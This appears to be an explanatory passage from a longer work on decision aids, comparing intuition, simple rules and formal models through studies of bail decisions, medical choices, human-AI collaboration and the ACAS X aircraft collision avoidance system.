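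In the case, each student led a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race, risking an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a substantial cost. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern on its own. A second showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that failure was almost certain in that day's cold weather, so withdrawing was the better choice.

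| | Students | Chose to race |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet trained | 108 | 72.2% |
| Trained | 182 | 58.8% |
| Trained up to 11 days earlier | 125 | 56.8% |
| Trained 43 to 52 days earlier | 57 | 63.2% |

Trained students were 13 percentage points less likely to make the wrong choice, a relative reduction of 19%, which the paper's abstract incorrectly gives as 29%. The effect did not weaken significantly after six weeks, but the later group was small, and its error rate was only nine percentage points below that of the untrained students.

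The students chose their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who had trained scored higher on a test of whether people stop to check a tempting wrong answer, though the game may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues got a similar result when they took such differences into account. They also compared only the students who had played the game within three days before or after the case, since these students had less reason to differ. Among them, 48% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not yet trained.

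This is the best evidence here that a short lesson can carry over to a different kind of decision. But it comes from one case at one school, the decision had no real consequences for the students, and most of those who were trained still made the wrong choice.

### Aids that present the problem differently

Training tries to change how people think in any situation, while a decision aid can make one particular problem easier. Morewedge and colleagues cite a study by Larrick and Jack Soll of how people compare cars. Over 10,000 miles, improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves 125 gallons, while improving one from 34 to 50 saves 94, even though the second improvement looks much bigger. Consumers recognised this more easily when they saw fuel use in gallons per 100 miles, which spared them the division. "Better" in this study meant seeing which change saves more fuel, which doesn't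 depend on anyone's tastes.

The best choice for a patient depends on what they value. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that describe the options, give the chances of benefit and harm, and help people work out what matters to them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a large review of trials of these aids in 2024. Compared with patients who received usual care, those who used an aid knew more about their options, judged the risks more accurately, and more often made an informed choice that fitted their values.

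Such an aid should help the patient who mistook a 0.8 chance of success for 0.6. But it may also shape the patient's values, which researchers then compare with the choice, and this could explain some of the better fit between the two. The review did not show that patients who used the aids were healthier afterwards. The aids may still have improved decisions, since a well-informed patient may reasonably turn down a treatment whose side effects matter more to them than its benefits.

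### Counting the cost of thinking

Every aid takes time to use, and so does thinking without one. Simon's idea of bounded rationality allows for this but leaves open how much thinking is enough. Resource-rational analysis, which the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, gives an answer by judging ways of deciding as well as the decisions themselves:

net value of a strategy = expected utility of the choices it leads to − cost of using it.

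Take the operation with a 0.8 chance of success, which had an expected utility of 76 compared with 70 for waiting. Suppose that 0.8 is an average over two kinds of patient. Two thirds of patients have a 0.9 chance of success and one third have a 0.6 chance, and this patient could find out which group they are in by studying their records. If the chance is 0.9, the operation is worth 83 and they should have it. If it is 0.6, the operation is worth 62 and they should wait. Studying the records first is therefore worth

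2/3 × 83 + 1/3 × 70 = 78.7

minus the effort. If the effort costs 1 unit of utility, they should study the records, but if it costs 4, they should have the operation without doing so. In the second case their choice is reasonable but may still be improvable in Bernheim's sense.

Working out how much thought to give a decision also takes thought. *Decision theory as an aid to private choice* (Brown, 2012) cites a rule of thumb that improving a $100,000 decision is worth about $1,000 of effort. Brown adds that it would make no sense to spend another $1,000 on deciding how to spend the first.

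A computer can work out a good strategy in advance, which can then be taught to people. Frederick Callaway and colleagues tried this in experiments published in 2022. Participants planned routes through a network in which each location brought a gain or a loss, and they could pay to reveal a location's value before setting off. The computer worked out which locations were worth checking and when to stop checking, and a program gave people feedback on what they chose to reveal. People who got this feedback learned to plan better than those who practised without it, and they could use what they had learned in some larger or different problems.

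"Better" meant a higher score after paying for information, which is what people should maximise according to resource-rational analysis. The computer could find the best strategy because the experimenters had fixed all the probabilities and costs. A person choosing a career has no network with known probabilities and costs to give the computer.

### What a formal model leaves out

Brown spent about 50 years helping people, companies and governments apply decision theory. He came to believe that formal models usually do worse than less formal aids, especially when those aids are combined. These include intuition, recognising familiar patterns, and watching for one's own biases. He thinks this is because a model can include only some of what a person knows and cares about, and measures even that imperfectly.

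In 1961 Brown advised an executive at Stanley Tools to put a new regional headquarters in southern Germany, using a model with the economic criteria the executive had given him. The executive chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children. Another time, Brown was running late for class and worked out in his head that it was worth risking a $50 fine to use a restricted traffic lane. He was so busy calculating that he forgot a police stop would certainly make him late.

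He used a model for one of his own medical decisions at the age of 55. His surgeon advised him to wait about ten years before replacing an arthritic hip. Brown valued an early replacement at 90 if it lasted and 50 if he needed another operation, and he valued waiting at 60. With a 40% chance of another operation, replacing the hip scored

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74,

so he should have it done immediately. The surgeon accepted his reasoning and agreed. Two months after the operation, Brown went to a high-impact aerobics class, although he had been told to avoid jolts, and dislodged the new hip. He was still limping 20 years later.

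In a more detailed version of the analysis, Brown had put the chance of another operation at 10% if he avoided jolts and 50% if he didn't, and he had been confident that he would avoid them. But even if he had known he wouldn't, replacing the hip would have scored 70, still better than waiting. So by his own numbers, the mistake didn't affect the choice, only what he did afterwards, which the model could not control.

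Brown makes exceptions for decisions that depend on a question of degree. His daughter, who was expecting twins, had to decide whether to try for natural births. A simple model reduced her problem to whether the chance of success was above a certain threshold. She was confident that it was, and both births went well.

Brown also thinks training in decision theory improves informal judgement. At 77 he had lost ten pounds in a year, and his doctor suggested waiting. Brown reasoned that cancer is more common at his age, and that losing a pound a month for ten months would be surprising unless he had it. He asked for tests, which found pancreatic cancer early enough for surgeons to remove it.

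Brown's stories explain well how a model can go wrong, but they are weak evidence that informal aids usually do better, because he doesn't compare similar people who used different methods. He also measures success by how close someone comes to an ideal choice that makes full use of everything in their mind, and nobody can observe that directly. His claim about training has more support, since Larrick and colleagues randomly assigned people to training, though they tested simple rules rather than the whole theory.

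### Using the theory to question an intuition

Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) accept in *Decision Theory Made Relevant* that managers rarely use formal models, but argue that the theory can still help when managers can't use it to calculate an answer. They describe three imaginary conversations between a manager and a decision theorist.

Suppose a manager wants to assign 12 salespeople to 12 territories at the lowest total travel cost. There are about 479 million possible assignments, but an algorithm can find the best one if the manager supplies the 144 costs, one for each pairing of salesperson and territory. Intuition can't improve on the result, and the manager doesn't need to understand the algorithm to use it.

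In the second, an investor wants to buy a stock, and nobody knows the probabilities. The theorist therefore works backwards and asks what the investor would have to believe for the purchase to make sense. Suppose the stock costs $100 and will be worth either $130 or $80 in a year, while a savings account would turn the $100 into $102. For someone who cares only about the average return, buying is better if

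130p + 80(1 − p) > 102,

which means that p, the chance of the higher price, must be above 0.44. The theorist can't say whether it is. But if the investor has been relying on a few memorable successes and finds that similar stocks rose only three times in ten, they have a reason to change their mind.

The third conversation is about whether Facebook should buy Instagram. The executive is unsure about the company's goals and doesn't trust any list of scenarios, let alone probabilities. The theorist offers models based on ranges of probabilities, the worst case, or similar past decisions, and lets the executive choose among them. The aim is to reach a decision that the executive considers better and to check whether its reasoning is coherent.

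Someone with enough models to choose from can justify almost any decision. Gilboa and colleagues recommend the method partly because managers may later have to defend their decisions to a boss. Brown says that it is easier to fit a model to a decision someone has already made than to use one to make it, and that his own analyses mostly reassured people and rarely changed what they did. The investor can guard against this by writing down, before looking at the record of similar stocks, the lowest chance of a rise at which they would still buy.

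## Field comparisons of intuition, simple rules and formal models

Brown judged formal models mostly from experience in his own career. The evidence is better for estimating probabilities, which is one part of deciding, because researchers can have experts and a statistical rule predict the same cases and compare how often each is right.

### Experts and statistical rules

Grove and Meehl (1996) review such comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The earliest they know of is from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists, who made their own predictions, were slightly better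 than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formal rule. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all of them, once a statistical error in one is corrected. In a study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly predicted the result for about 81% of patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. The experts often had more information than the rule used. College counsellors who had interviewed new students and seen their test scores and an eight-page questionnaire predicted men's college grades less accurately than an equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades. For women, the counsellors and the equation were about equally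 accurate.

Grove later found 136 studies of this kind, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. He counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The rule won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were ties. Grove and Meehl call this literature almost entirely consistent, which overstates the case because nearly half the studies were ties. But the rules rarely lost, they usually cost less, and in most of the studies the experts had extra information that evidently didn't help them much.

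A good prediction supplies the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility, but not the utilities. A parole board that knows a prisoner has a 0.3 chance of reoffending must still weigh that risk against keeping someone in prison who would probably not reoffend.

### Why crude rules do well

A rule gives each fact the same weight every time, while a person may weigh a fact differently from day to day or be swayed by an irrelevant detail. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a way to see how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. Researchers fit an equation to an expert's own predictions and then use the equation in place of the expert. They fit it without data on the outcomes, so it captures only how the expert tends to weigh the facts.

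The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The random weights have the correct signs but arbitrary sizes. For the last column, researchers estimated the best weights from some cases and tested them on others.

| What was predicted | Experts or students | Equation fitted to their predictions | Random weights | Equal weights | Estimated weights |
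|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In every row, the equation predicted better than the people whose judgments it modeled. If their predictions were the equation's score plus random error, the error would multiply the score's correlation with the outcome by the square root of the share of variation that comes from the score. For the Illinois students, that share would be (0.33/0.50)², or about 0.44, so more than half of the variation in their predictions would be random error.

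But random weights did about as well as the experts' own, so the experts' sense of how much each fact mattered added little. They contributed by knowing which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome. In another study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation combining the features the same doctors had noted did predict survival.

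Equal weights work because the exact weights seldom matter much. If two unrelated facts, X and Y, are measured on the same scale, the scores from X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8, even though each rule gives double weight to a different fact. The correlation is even higher if the facts tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do. Both facts must be on the same scale, because adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would leave the grades with almost no influence. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did less well.

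### When there is too little data

Equal weights did clearly worse than estimated ones at telling neurosis from psychosis and slightly better at predicting grades, but in the Oregon faculty study they won easily. Dawes warns that estimated weights are unreliable unless there are about 15 or 20 cases for each fact. With fewer, the equation fits accidents of the sample. Statisticians describe this with a formula for the average squared error of a prediction:

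error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise.

Bias is how far a method misses on average, and variance is how much its predictions would change if it were fitted to a different sample. *Model complexity*, a set of course notes, attributes much of the success of equal weights to the trade-off between the two. Equal weights are usually a little wrong, but they don't vary with the sample.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made this central to a defence of heuristics. One heuristic he studied is take-the-best. Someone using it to guess which of two cities is larger first checks the most reliable cue, such as whether either city is a capital. If that cue separates the cities, the person decides on that cue alone, and otherwise goes on to the next one. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, fitting every method to half the items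 in each set and testing it on the other half.

| Method | Correct on the items used for fitting | Correct on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression (estimated weights) | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% |

Regression fit the existing data best but predicted new cases least accurately. The differences are small, and complex methods tend to match or outperform the heuristic as the number of examples grows. Still, the heuristic reached the same accuracy with much less information.

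The standard theory of investment recommends the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 versions of this method with dividing the money equally among the available assets. None of the versions consistently did better than equal division across seven sets of market data.

The method depends on numbers that an investor has to estimate. With 25 assets, there are 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. The averages are the hardest to estimate. If an asset's return typically varies by 20 percentage points from year to year, ten years of data give an average with a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. Two funds with the same true average of 8% could easily show ten-year averages of 13% and 4%, and the optimiser would then put most of the money into the fund that had been lucky.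 DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that an investor with 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before the basic method could be expected to beat equal division.

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek replied in 2012 that the comparison had concentrated on portfolios with unusually high estimation risk and heavy trading. They designed optimising methods that trade less, and these beat equal division. So the earlier result doesn't show that formal models can't help investors. An investor who treats rough estimates as exact is solving the wrong problem, and equal division is one simple way to avoid that.

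### The bail study

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail, where the average stay is about two months. Under state law, the judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 of these decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

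The researchers fitted a model to 443,751 cases and tested it on another 110,938. The model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

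That doesn't prove the judges were wrong, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of experts and rules for mostly ignoring this problem. Dawes's figure of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee, for example, covers only 23 of the students it had admitted. The missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one is hostile in court and the judge jails him. If the hostile man was the greater risk, the released man's good behaviour makes both look safe when judged by their records alone.

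To avoid this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues first compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases go to whichever judge is working that day. Strict judges jail some people whom lenient judges would release, and the lenient judges' cases show how such people behave when released. The researchers asked what would have happened if the strict judges had chosen the additional people to jail by highest predicted risk.

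| Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges | Increase in share jailed | Reduction in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same reduction | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, with the same share jailed | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges jailed people from the whole range of predicted risk while riskier defendants went free, so they hadn't just set a lower limit for acceptable risk.

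Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated replacing all the judges' decisions with a ranking by predicted risk. The ranking would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. At the judges' release rate, the ranking would reduce failures to appear by 24.7%. It could instead jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These figures depend on the estimated outcomes, but the researchers report similar results even when they assumed that judges had noticed a lot that the records leave out.

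In a further test they repeated the exercise Dawes describes, fitting a model to the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing first the defendants whom the model predicted judges were most likely to release worked much better than the judges' real decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual policy, perhaps a mood or a defendant's appearance, seems on average to have misled them.

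### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation doesn't specify how bad jailing someone is compared with a missed court date. If jailing someone for two months is as bad as 0.4 missed court dates, a judge should jail only defendants whose risk of missing one is above 0.4. Someone who cares more about liberty, or about the jobs people lose while in jail, will set the threshold higher. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid the question by showing that the ranking could improve one outcome without worsening the other.

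Judges may also care about violence, although New York law bars them from considering public safety, or about how many Black and Hispanic defendants they jail. Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the ranking would reduce violent crime too, and that they could design it to reduce racial disparities at the same time. This makes the comparison unusually clear for bail. They warn against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where judges also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse, so a better prediction of reoffending would not show that a sentence was better.

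The simulation also includes only two acts, jail and release, and omits others such as sending reminders. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that text message reminders cut failures to appear by about a fifth in a New York trial with people summoned for minor offences. Many people had forgotten their court dates, and nobody could have identified reminders as an option by ranking people by risk.

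### When judges see the scores

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) notes that algorithms are already widely used in American criminal justice. In bail hearings, however, they usually only advise the judge. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases there and found a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and new offences rose slightly. These results fall far short of the simulated gains, seemingly mainly because judges didn't follow the scores.

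People can have good reason to override a formula. In Meehl's example, a formula might give a 0.9 chance that a professor who goes to the cinema every week will go tonight, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore it. Whether overrides help in practice depends on how often people correctly identify such exceptions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would also prevent these judges from improving on it.

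Risk scores can also affect affluent and poor defendants differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, with or without an estimate of their risk. Seeing the estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants and raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poor ones. The judges apparently interpreted the same kind of information differently depending on the defendant's wealth.

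Judges can also use a rule simple enough to apply by hand. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer describes a method that selects a few useful facts, estimates their weights, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. Jongbin Jung and colleagues, who designed the method, found that a bail rule using only age and past failures to appear was about as accurate as complex models. Rounding loses precision, but a judge can see how the score is calculated and notice when it leaves out something important.

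### People deciding together with AI systems

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI systems, most of which were older than today's. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. They tended to beat this standard when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. They also fell short more often on tasks that required a choice than on tasks such as writing.

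A reviewer can correct some of a system's errors and still lower its overall accuracy. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. A reviewer corrects 6 of its 10 errors but also overturns 12 of its correct answers, leaving 84 right. To improve on the system, the reviewer must be right in more than half of the overrides, which gets harder as the system gets better. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) found that people who could tell when a model would help also tended to be good forecasters themselves, so those who most need help may be the worst at judging when to take it.

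In an experiment reported in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models released in 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group using whatever methods they liked. Users often left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion from a model. Newer models may ask better questions, so the exact gap is probably out of date, but testing the models alone would not have revealed it.

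Results are better where the division of work is planned. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, while in the other group two radiologists read every scan. Results published in 2025 showed that 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had about the same rate of false alarms. A follow-up in 2026 reported 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women found between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other. The trial supports this division of work over having two radiologists read every scan, though it didn't test the AI system alone.

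Another approach is to let people decide first and interrupt them only when something looks wrong. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that works this way in 39,849 patient visits. In their 2025 report, doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

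Using a decision aid may also weaken the skill it replaces. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors who had started using AI in some colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If AI use did contribute to it, people who review an AI system's output could also get worse at catching its errors the longer they use it.

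### When intuition deserves trust

Some experts have intuitions that are hard to improve on. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who ordered crews out of buildings that were about to collapse, and nurses who recognised infections in premature babies before blood tests confirmed them. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent years documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out why their views of experts differed so much. In 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

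For intuitive judgments to be trustworthy, the cues a person can perceive must be reliably connected to what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions. People who pick stocks get plenty of feedback, but the market has few stable patterns to learn. People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience without good feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor whose predictions that patients would develop typhoid were usually correct because he infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands.

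Bail judges get poor feedback on their decisions. They never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released, and they may not hear about the people they did release until months later, if at all. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) shows how much feedback can matter. In an earlier experiment, laypeople who were told immediately after each answer whether it was right predicted reoffending as accurately as a commercial algorithm. Lin and colleagues replicated this result, but when they withheld the feedback, the algorithms' advantage over people was particularly large.

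Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, whether someone should trust a hunch depends on how many similar cases they have seen and how soon they found out about their mistakes, not on how sure they feel.

### Tossing a coin over a major decision

Few people get much practice at leaving a job or a partner, and nobody finds out how life would have gone otherwise. To study such choices, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't decide could toss a virtual coin, with heads usually meaning that they should make a change. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt sent them surveys two and six months later.

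For important decisions, people who had made a change reported being happier than those who hadn't. That alone proves little, because people with good prospects may be more willing to leave a job. But chance determined how the coin landed. Somewhat more than half of the people who answered the surveys had done what it told them, so heads made a change considerably more likely. Levitt could therefore compare everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whether or not they had obeyed:

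effect of changing = difference in average happiness ÷ difference in the share who changed.

To use invented numbers, if 55% changed after heads and 30% after tails, and those who got heads were 0.25 points happier on average, changing would have added an average of one point for the people whom the coin swayed. In the real data, Levitt found that people facing important decisions were happier six months later if the coin had told them to change. He concluded in his 2021 paper that people may be too cautious about such decisions.

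The result applies to people who were so undecided that a coin could move them, and who had found a website run by Steven Levitt, who co-wrote *Freakonomics*. Someone with a clear reason to stay in a marriage can't conclude anything from it. Many participants didn't answer the later surveys, and those for whom the coin's advice had worked out may have been more likely to reply. Participants also rated their own happiness, and people who have just left a job may want to believe they were right. However, Levitt also asked some of their friends and relatives, whose answers showed the same pattern.

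The calculation also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision. The result would be misleading if people who got heads but made no change felt worse for having ignored the coin. Even so, this is rare evidence on large real-life choices. It gives some reason to make a major change when someone has thought hard about it and still finds the options evenly balanced.

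## Machines built to solve their decision problem explicitly

When two airliners are about to collide, their crews have less than a minute to decide what to do, so engineers have to settle in advance what the warning system will advise. They have done this twice, first with rules that experts wrote by hand and later by calculating which advice has the highest expected utility. The two systems can therefore be compared on the same task.

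### Rules that experts wrote

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry, is an independent backup. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one comes too close, tells the crew to climb, descend or level off. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it works in simplified form:

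1. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines, and continues only if they will soon pass too close to each other.
2. It calculates the results of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance.
3. In that direction, it picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough distance, for example 400 feet.

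Many more rules cover poor tracking data, encounters with several aircraft, and when to strengthen or reverse the advice.

These rules work well. Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by about 62 if both carry it and both crews follow its advice. But crews don't always follow it. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew obeyed a controller who told them to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS could have prevented this by reversing its advice to the second crew, but its rules didn't allow that. Engineers later added a rule that allows a reversal in this situation.

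TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Engineers have found this hard to fix because it is difficult to predict how changing one rule will affect safety and the number of alerts.

### Markov decision processes

The newer system, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table. For each situation, the table lists the expected penalty for every piece of advice the system could give, and the system gives the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

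To calculate the table, engineers treat an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a decision problem in which an agent chooses repeatedly, and each act affects the situation it will face next. It has four parts:

- a set of states. In the version for airliners, a state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the last advice given, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally;
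- a set of acts, which here are the possible pieces of advice, including none;
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking act a in state s leads to state s′;
- the cost c(s, a) of taking act a in state s. Many writers use rewards instead and maximise them.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and act, not on anything earlier. The state has to include the last advice because reversing that advice carries an extra penalty.

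Let J(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)], summed over all next states s′

If the process has no fixed end, J(s′) is usually multiplied by a discount factor below 1, so that later costs count for less. An encounter between aircraft ends quickly, so it doesn't need a discount factor.

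This is the expected utility rule with costs in place of utilities, but how good an act is depends on how well the agent will choose afterwards. The engineers therefore work backwards from the moment of a possible collision, when the cost of each state is known, using a method called dynamic programming. Gustafsson's academic reasoned the same way from the dean's last offer.

The problem may need as many as 10 million states, and the number of possible paths through them exceeds the number of particles in the universe. But dynamic programming evaluates each state only once, and in 2012 a desktop computer could fill the table in about ten minutes. Simon was right that no person could do this, but a computer can in this case, partly because engineers reduced the encounter to five variables.

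### When to alert

Suppose an alert counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 10,000. If the risk of collision is p without an alert and q with one, not alerting has an expected loss of 10,000p and alerting has an expected loss of 1 + 10,000q. Alerting is better when p − q is greater than 1/10,000.

| Risk without an alert | Risk with an alert | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of alerting | Better act |
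|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0005 | 30 | 6 | Alert |
| 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 3 | 3.5 | Stay silent |

In the second row, the risk itself is greater than 0.0001, but the alert removes too little of it to be worth its cost.

The system can also wait. Suppose the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude and is equally likely to drift above or below. If the system tells the crew to climb now, the risk is zero if the other aircraft drifts below and 0.002 if it drifts above, so the expected cost is 1 + 10,000 × 0.001 = 11. If it waits, it can pick the right direction, but the crew will have less time, which leaves a risk of 0.0002 either way. The expected cost is then 1 + 10,000 × 0.0002 = 3, so the system should wait.

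In a simplified version of the real calculation, the best choice is also to wait when the aircraft are nearly level with each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. TCAS has no such delay, so the calculation revealed an improvement that experienced designers had missed.

Because its sensors are imperfect, the system in flight assigns probabilities to the states it might be in and uses them to average the costs in the table. If advice to climb costs 6 in a state with probability 0.7 and 40 in a state with probability 0.3, its average cost is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 40 = 16.2. This is an approximation, because the costs in the table were calculated as if the system would always know its exact state.

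Nobody knew at the start how many unnecessary alerts were worth accepting to prevent one collision. The engineers spent 15 months simulating encounters, reviewing the results with experts, and adjusting the system. This is a little like reflective equilibrium, since verdicts about particular encounters helped set the penalties, which determined the advice in millions of others. The experts still had to make judgements, but they no longer had to write a rule for each situation.

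### How ACAS X compares with TCAS

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives results for a late development version of ACAS X. A near collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

| Measure | Simulated encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of near collision, model of US air traffic | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 | 20% |
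| Probability of near collision, second set | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 | 17% |
| Probability of near collision, third set (much riskier encounters) | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 | 54% |
| Alerts | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Reversals of advice | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS X was safer than TCAS and gave about half as many alerts. Just raising TCAS's alert threshold would probably lead to fewer alerts but more collisions, so this is good evidence that the calculated advice is better. But the results come from simulations run by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design both systems.

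ACAS X did worse in situations its designers had left out of the model. In the 2012 tests, it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. The designers hadn't modelled these approaches because they are dangerous only if someone makes a mistake.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X would fail and TCAS would not. They treated the search as a Markov decision process, with rewards for causing a near collision and for doing so through likely events. Starting from 2,700 situations, they found 28 such encounters, all very unusual. In the reverse search, they found 39 in which only TCAS failed. Some of ACAS X's failures happened because it alerts later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

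In another test, with three aircraft, the system sometimes told all of them to climb or descend at the same rate, so they gained no vertical distance from each other. The developers of both systems were already working on this problem. Test flights also revealed faults that simulations had missed, including some in how the system tracked other aircraft.

### Certification and use

US and European standards bodies completed the specification for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in 2018. The UN's aviation agency made it an international standard in 2022, and Europe approved its use in March 2025. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa is replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft.

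In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. An official testified, according to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have issued the airliner's crew an instruction to manoeuvre, because both withhold such instructions at low altitude. More accurate calculation doesn't help if the designers have ruled out the action that is needed. A prototype for helicopters, ACAS Xr, would have warned the helicopter's crew of nearby traffic 73 seconds before the collision.

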